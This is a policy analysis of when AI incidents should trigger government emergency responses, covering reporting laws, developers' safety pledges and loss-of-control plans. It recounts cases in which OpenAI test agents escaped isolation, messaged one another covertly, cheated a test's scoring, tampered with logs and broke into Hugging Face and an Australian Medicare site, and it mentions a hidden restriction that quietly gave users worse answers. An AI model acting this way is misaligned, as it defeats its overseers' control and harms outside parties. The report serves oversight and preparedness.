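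Anthropic hid one of its restrictions on Fable 5, which limited the model's help with building advanced AI models, from the users affected. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A user who is refused help can look elsewhere, but a user who unknowingly gets a deliberately worse answer may rely on it.

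Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, although OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to research.

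### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A developer loses the most by delaying when its rivals keep going. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now expects to delay a dangerous model only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an automated system that would find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met that goal in October, three months early.

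Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Governments had done less than it had hoped to bind everyone to the same rules. The science had also proved ambiguous. Because models passed the quick tests for biological risk, Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either.

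The first reason fits the cost-loss rule. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model two months later, a pause avoids two months of danger instead of several years, so the probability needed to justify pausing is higher. But every company can say this about the others. OpenAI's framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If all the companies reason this way, none will pause, even when each would prefer all of them to pause.

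Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken anyway, including its aggressive biology filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that the steps were costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. Calvin's objection also still holds, because a company can stop taking voluntary steps whenever they become too costly.

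Anthropic took another such step in late November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted this, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and asked for legislation to control the pace for everyone.

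On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A shared threshold would make each company's pause more useful, because a rival could no longer release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. Someone other than the companies would still need to check who had crossed the threshold.

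## Laws, national plans and proposals for AI emergencies

AI developers still decide for themselves when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the largest must now tell governments about some incidents their models cause. Most of these duties apply only after an incident has done harm. The laws also give officials little power to act on a report, so a government that wanted to prevent a forecast AI disaster would mostly have to use emergency powers written for other hazards.

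### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
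- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it still requires the developer to judge how bad the outcome could be. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

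Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A forecast of harm alone does not trigger the 24-hour rule, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. Except in cases of deception, the rule therefore covers incidents that have already done harm and may do more.

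Large developers must also send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. They must do so even if no harm has occurred, but this schedule is too slow for an emergency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

New York's legislature first chose a broader trigger. Under the 2025 text of its RAISE Act, developers would have had 72 hours to report certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of "an increased risk of critical harm", according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The legislature replaced that text in 2026, before it took effect. The final law applies from 1 January 2027 and keeps the 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It defines catastrophic risk as California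 does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and appears to use the same four kinds of incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still says reporting will help the government monitor advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public", but most of its incident categories seem to apply only after someone is injured.

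The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several countries' rules and explains that the code is voluntary, but that developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rules | Incidents that require harm | Incidents that don't | Deadline |
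|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills; harm from a catastrophic risk | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
| New York, 2025 text (replaced) | Known critical harm | Listed events, such as weight theft, that show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
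| New York, final text | Apparently as in California | Apparently as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft; some breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |

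Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody has been hurt yet. A developer that follows the EU code has five days to report the theft. In California, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to an injury or a death. If the model copied itself to a rented server instead, California's classification would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer in the process.

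The cost-loss rule suggests that California has set this threshold too high. If a report cost $100,000 in lawyers' and officials' time, and early notice would avoid $100 million of loss from an attack, reporting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such an attack was above 0.1%. After the theft of a dangerous model, the chance is plausibly higher than that. Waiting for injuries makes more sense for expensive measures, such as shutting down data centres, than for reporting.

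### What officials can do with a report

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report safety incidents, but it doesn't give the state the power to activate an emergency response. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor or other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to switch off a model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the law.

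For anything more, the governor would have to rely on California's general emergency law, which covers conditions of disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property. Peril can exist before any harm occurs, so a governor could perhaps proclaim an emergency over a stolen model. The same law has an automatic trigger for war, but California has no equivalent for AI. A state of war emergency begins as soon as the federal government warns that an enemy attack is probable or imminent, even if the governor proclaims nothing.

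The European Commission has more direct authority. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that refuses. The Commission can do all this before anyone is hurt, but an evaluation takes time, so these powers suit a danger that develops over weeks better than one that develops overnight.

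Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) states that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But in July the EU postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The paper's larger criticism is that all these laws depend on a government being able to trace an incident to its cause, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify who would do so.

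### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. A single entry is limited evidence of that, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's existing AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

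A government standards committee, TC260, issued a more detailed guide in September 2025. It sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. It follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Under that law, local governments can act on a forecast by issuing colour-coded warnings when a disaster is imminent or has become more likely. The warnings cover natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, but it is unclear whether an AI incident would count as an accident.

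Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' capability thresholds for the early-warning phase. Each developer would publish a safety framework and run its tests at set intervals, so that officials would learn that a model had crossed a threshold before anyone misused it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

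The proposal depends on information that Chinese developers rarely publish. Three Chinese companies promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul and none had produced one, though several other signatories had also failed to. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore want regulators to require both the tests and the frameworks. They cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments.

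Chinese regulators have acted on a forecast of AI harm without using the emergency plan. Early in 2026, many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. Central regulators soon restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important data. The restriction imposed little burden and was easy to reverse, so a modest probability of lost data was enough to justify it.

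### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain has no law that requires AI developers to report incidents. Its national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that makes other problems worse over time, rather than an acute emergency. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the risk assessment behind the register would miss many AI disasters anyway, because it looks only a few years ahead and leaves out risks below a minimum likelihood. In 2026 the government tested 23 of its response capabilities, such as evacuation, in a National Capabilities Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues call this the only active British route to preparing for an acute AI crisis. COBR, the government's crisis committee, could still meet about such a crisis, since its rules cover harm that hasn't happened yet.

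Australia appears to have no reporting law for frontier AI and no published emergency plan specifically for it. It would handle an AI crisis through the four-tier system, probably with the Department of Home Affairs leading the response to an AI-run cyber attack and the National Emergency Management Agency leading the response to any unfamiliar kind of crisis.

The United States has no federal law on reporting AI incidents. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on officials to add AI to existing incident-response plans. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already urged the government to plan for several threats, including loss of control of AI, before knowing which would occur.

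The president's main economic emergency law covers an "unusual and extraordinary threat", even if it has not yet done any harm. But the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, so the law is much better suited to a foreigner who has stolen a model than to a threat from an American company's own model.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior members of the National Security Council and recommended a response to a simulated robot insurgency. An exercise like this gives officials practice, but it doesn't settle what evidence should prompt them to meet.

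### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In April 2026 a team led by Francesca Gomez proposed rules for when an AI incident should lead to an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, then checked how the rules would have handled ten cases. They put eight questions to each incident in order:

1. Did AI help cause it?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many exclude military uses?
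3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of one to five?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

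A "yes" to the third question means immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. This rule follows the model of the short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report to WHO. Otherwise, an incident qualifies for escalation only if it has a severity of at least four and cross-border spread. Lesser incidents may lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

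| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
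| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news written with AI | Escalate |
| Websites linked to Russia planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

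The rules worked best on single, severe events in which AI played an obvious part, such as the espionage. They worked poorly on harm that builds up, such as the images that Grok users were making at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. One image might score two or three for severity, but Gomez and colleagues scored millions of them together at four or five. An assessor who scored each image separately would therefore never escalate the case.

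Even the combined scores depended on judgement. The team reports that the Grok and psychological cases escalated on severity, but that neither reached level four in any category of harm under the scale's own descriptions. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale has no way of adding these up, so another team could have followed the same rules and discarded both cases.

The ricin plot shows that the order of the questions can cause a missed activation. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed at the first question and never reached the rule about weapons. Investigators of a real plot might need weeks to find out whether a chatbot had helped, and a provisional alert would have few drawbacks in the meantime.

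Gomez and colleagues trace these problems to missing definitions and missing data. Nobody can score a harm that has no agreed category, and a trigger can't work if the person applying it lacks the necessary information. A developer may see a thief copy its model but not what the thief does next, and a hospital may see the victims without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues find the same weaknesses in existing laws. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together, while the EU Act depends on developers recognising breaches of fundamental-rights law that lawyers might dispute for months.

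Some proposals would allow escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, no single organisation can see the whole danger, and severe, irreversible harm is highly likely without action. The likelihood condition is stricter than necessary. Sending a message to another government takes little effort, so a 1% chance of catastrophe should be enough to justify it.

For continuous harm, one recommendation is to watch for a change in its rate. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that responded to the existence of such users would always be on, while one that responded to a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would go off when about 70,000 more people showed such signs. Banks monitor fraud in a similar way, but they first agreed on what to count, which AI companies haven't done.

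The test is weak evidence of how often the rules would go wrong in practice, because the same team wrote the rules, chose the cases and judged the results, and there were only ten cases. The team also didn't run the rules on a large set of ordinary incidents, so the test provides no false-alarm ratio.

### Incidents that weaken a safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This would be a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. After release, any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency.

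For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack the power grid. If the developer then found that the model had given a user such help, it would have to report this even if no power outage had followed. American nuclear plants already report problems that have caused no harm. In 2024 one notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

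The report wouldn't activate an emergency response by itself. The agency would decide whether to coordinate containment, for instance by helping grid companies restore power. It could later investigate the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega admits that his definition rewards developers for making few claims, since a developer that claims nothing can't be proved wrong. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But almost any misuse weakens such a broad claim at least slightly, and he doesn't settle how much weakening should count. The proposal also covers only models already released to the public, so it might not apply to an incident during internal testing, like the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

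### Responding to a loss of control

The other proposals concentrate on AI systems that escape human control. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. The recommendations are mostly for definitions, criteria and procedures that still have to be written. The report doesn't specify which official would activate a response or what evidence would oblige them to.

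*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers part of the missing scale. It calls an event a "deviation" if its harm stays below the US government's threshold for a national-level disaster. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. These grades describe outcomes, so officials would have to forecast an event's severity before using them to decide on a response.

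*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI is deliberately working against human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which cut systems off at a preset limit without waiting for a human decision, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Operators can then restore the systems quickly. For a hostile AI, it recommends steps that people authorise one by one, with more senior officials approving the more drastic ones.

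| Class | Against accidents | Against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off switches; human checks | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks | Cutting networks and computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for an imminent threat that humanity will lose control of its future. Class 2 would require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He rarely recommends circuit breakers for this class, because a false activation could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

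His plan leaves out how to detect or confirm an incident, although the choice of response depends on that. An AI working against its developers would have good reason to make the incident look like an accident, and operators who were deceived might restore its network connection too soon.

### Planning the response instead of the trigger

In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues doubt that governments can rank AI threats well enough to plan for the most likely ones. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations for it didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues instead ask which abilities a government would need in many different disasters.

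They built a library of 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentrated power, biological weapons and cyber attacks. Within each group they chose scenarios that differ, for example in whether anyone intends the harm. They then listed 65 abilities a government might need, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a model or a data centre. Raters judge whether each ability would help in a scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others.

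In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 abilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities a government might choose. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only about one of the 28 scenarios, while restricting a model's deployment was decisive in about nine. Raters thought officials could improvise only one of the 13 abilities in most cases. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

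These results are provisional because the researchers rated the abilities themselves and gave each one at most two ratings. The method also still relies partly on prediction because, as the team acknowledges, counting all scenarios equally gives more weight to whichever kind is most common in the library.

The team deliberately left triggers out of the plan, so it would not activate a response, but it could still shorten one. Officials who have already chosen a lead agency and met the developers' security staff can wait longer for evidence. Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes a related case for drafting international crisis agreements in advance, so that governments don't have to negotiate a full treaty first.

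### Objections to emergency powers

The strongest objection is that governments would use drastic powers on forecasts that experts dispute. Suppose shutting down power grids would kill 10 million people, and would save 8 billion if an AI were about to end human life. The cost-loss threshold is then 0.125%. A government that acted on a forecast of 0.2% would be following the rule, but 499 in 500 such shutdowns would be false activations, each killing 10 million people. No one can reliably tell a 0.2% chance of such an event from a 0.02% chance.

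Gruetzemacher's requirement of extremely strong evidence would prevent that mistake, but he concedes that officials may be unlikely to get such evidence quickly. His better proposal is to make shutdowns less deadly by building up food supplies, medical stocks and backup power. This would reduce the harm from a false activation and make the decision less dependent on a disputed number. The reserves would also be useful in storms and wars, so governments could start building them without agreeing about AI.

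Deciding when to end the emergency is also difficult. Gruetzemacher proposes keeping each measure against a hostile AI in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. But copies of the AI could lie dormant on ordinary computers, so officials might never be sure. A legal expiry date, like the 30-day limit on British emergency regulations, would at least make ministers justify every extension.

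Governments also depend on developers for most of the evidence. A company has a commercial reason to play down an incident, and perhaps to exaggerate a rival's. Ortega proposes giving investigators extensive access to the model and its records. California protects employees who report dangers, and New York must let the public report incidents too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for an AI copying itself, which would give officials a source other than the developer. Some threats leave no trace in a developer's systems. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, point out that intelligence agencies and journalists, not AI companies, uncovered some state-run influence campaigns.

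Secrecy makes these forecasts harder to check. California restricts reports about developers' internal use of their models to officials who need to know, partly because the details could help an attacker. The public therefore cannot judge whether an activation was sound. WHO faced the same complaint in 2009, when it withheld its advisers' names. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report on the incidents the office has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The yearly report may reveal a pattern of needless alarms, but it will come too late to correct individual ones.

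Broad triggers could also produce more reports than officials can read carefully. If an agency received 1,000 a year and only two needed urgent action, staff might begin to skim. The usual solution is to grade warnings by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels. The first three are no sign of loss of control anywhere, signs in research only, and isolated incidents in real use. Researchers have already seen models deceive testers and resist shutdown, so the lowest level probably can't be reached, and people may stop noticing a warning that is always on.

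Graded scales can also fail in the opposite way, if each step up seems too small to justify a response. Zhang and colleagues quote the policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" when Anthropic moved away from all-or-nothing thresholds. A scale can guard against this if each level requires a named official to take a specific action, as the four emergency classes at American nuclear plants do.

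## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The attack injured nobody, and no government appears to have activated an emergency response. But the companies have published timelines detailed enough to check who could have acted on a forecast of the harm on each date.

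### From the first signs to the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online.

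Agents had started doing both in May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders responsible for security incidents still didn't understand its significance in early July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the service. The responders then rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

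Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board that week (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

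The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored. Most had already found the answers by cheating, but kept going to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Anyone forecasting the harm from the agents' goal would have expected very little.

| Date, 2026 | Harm so far | Harm that someone could reasonably project | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents misuse a few Hugging Face users' accounts | More misuse of outside websites | One OpenAI team knows of some messages and internet access |
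| 27 June | Agents control an internal OpenAI service | An outage, or attacks on outside systems | OpenAI's on-call staff know part of it |
| 5 July | The service has failed | The agents try again after the restart | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents take data and credentials from Hugging Face | Theft of customers' data, or tampering with models that others download | Hugging Face detects an intruder; OpenAI is unaware |
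| 16 July | Hugging Face has removed the intruder | An unidentified attacker strikes other companies | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public |
| 20 July | Agents have also taken control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Other break-ins that nobody has found yet | OpenAI and Hugging Face; the public a day later |
| 26 August | OpenAI has shut down the models responsible | Similar attacks by other models | Anyone who reads the published reports |

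The projections in the table are judgements made with hindsight, and people at the time may have had good reasons to see less danger. The actual harm stayed fairly small throughout, but OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

### The decision not to stop the test

The best opportunity to act on a forecast came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. If stopping the test would have cost $1 million in delays, and a break-in by the agents at another company would have caused $50 million of avoidable damage, then by the cost-loss rule stopping was worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 2%. The staff knew that the agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network. It is hard to see how they could have been 98% sure that the agents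 would not break into another company.

They may not have asked that question, though. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so suspicious traffic probably looked normal. The staff had correctly identified its source, but their severity forecast was wrong because they didn't expect the agents to do serious damage outside the test.

If the system had classed the alert as severe, staff should have paused the test that day under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, because they couldn't have shown that the alert was false. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. This list would have helped more in June than the time limit, because staff already had the facts and needed to know how seriously to take them.

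OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a monitor can easily do well on a case its designers have just studied. OpenAI also does not give a false-alarm ratio for the system.

### Finding out whose agents they were

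Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards against misuse can evidently also slow down responders who don't have another model ready.

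OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. A separate alert led OpenAI to investigate an attack on its own systems, and on 20 July it connected that attack to the Hugging Face break-in. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's records.

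That separate alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over a computing cluster. If someone had been paged at once, the 30-minute rule would have called for a pause by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents reached the secrets.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down. Six days later it found another version still running. The broader training pauses in August and September came too late to affect this attack. They were activated on a forecast, to prevent another attack, and they cost far more than stopping a single test in June would have.

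OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. In August OpenAI described it as comparable in scale and not intended for release. These descriptions don't strictly conflict, but officials estimating the danger might have reached a different figure in July than in August.

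### Which triggers would have worked

No inquiry appears to have published a test of existing emergency triggers against these dates. The test below is therefore hypothetical, and assumes that each set of rules applied to the companies involved. It also depends on hindsight, because it starts from an attack known to have happened and leaves out the similar alerts that came to nothing.

Under a discretionary framework like Britain's, officials advise on whether to activate COBR. They could not have acted in June, because nobody outside OpenAI knew of the danger. On 16 July they would have learned that one company had suffered a break-in and had already contained it. A lead department could have handled that, so COBR would probably not have been activated, although officials could have asked for regular reports and warned other companies about an unidentified attacker.

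The case for activation was stronger on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. One of Britain's reasons for activating COBR is a rare event that departs from planners' assumptions, and an attack on a company by hundreds of AI agents working together would qualify. Ministers could have convened departments and pressed OpenAI for a list of other possible victims. But the attack had ended eight days earlier, and COBR could not have ordered OpenAI to stop training.

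Under California's reporting law, the attack could have counted only as an incident of deception, because it caused no injuries or catastrophe. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, which a lawyer might call deceiving the developer. But OpenAI could reasonably have disputed that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the law applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 27 June, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August.

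OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July. If the EU's voluntary code covered an internal research model, and if the takeover was serious enough to report, the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, one day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the report would have described an outage inside OpenAI, so officials would have had little reason to warn Hugging Face that evening.

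Of these rules, only OpenAI's new internal ones could clearly have stopped the attack, but they didn't exist yet. Only OpenAI had the information in time.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident in Australia shows how long such information can stay inside a company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that the government gave parliament in November. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

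OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw and took the site offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

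The site closed 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the incident and another 29 to report it, and the Australian agency took the remaining five. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery could have brought the email forward from 10 September to 15 August. But it could not have shortened the first 54 days, and no Australian trigger could have worked during that time, however low its threshold, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the incident.

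OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). An agency doesn't need to know why the agent attacked a website in order to protect it. Still, it is natural for a company to check first, because it looks foolish if it reports a break-in and then has to withdraw the claim. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to report with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

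OpenAI has apparently changed its practice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that live monitoring of its models during tests helped the company tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

Partial information can be wrong whether it comes from the company or from a government. In September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's visits to other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). According to the later reconstruction, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

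Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. The rating fairly described the harm done but was a poor basis for deciding whom to tell. An agent from the same company might have entered other government systems, and the AI Safety Institute was the body most likely to ask about that. The agency's security chief said he hadn't involved the institute yet because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw.

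### What the Australian inquiries recommended

A parliamentary committee on AI, one of two inquiries that have responded, wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee found the breach showed the need for robust safeguards on Australian data. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. Experts already in place could have shortened the 29-day delay, and perhaps the 54 days before it.

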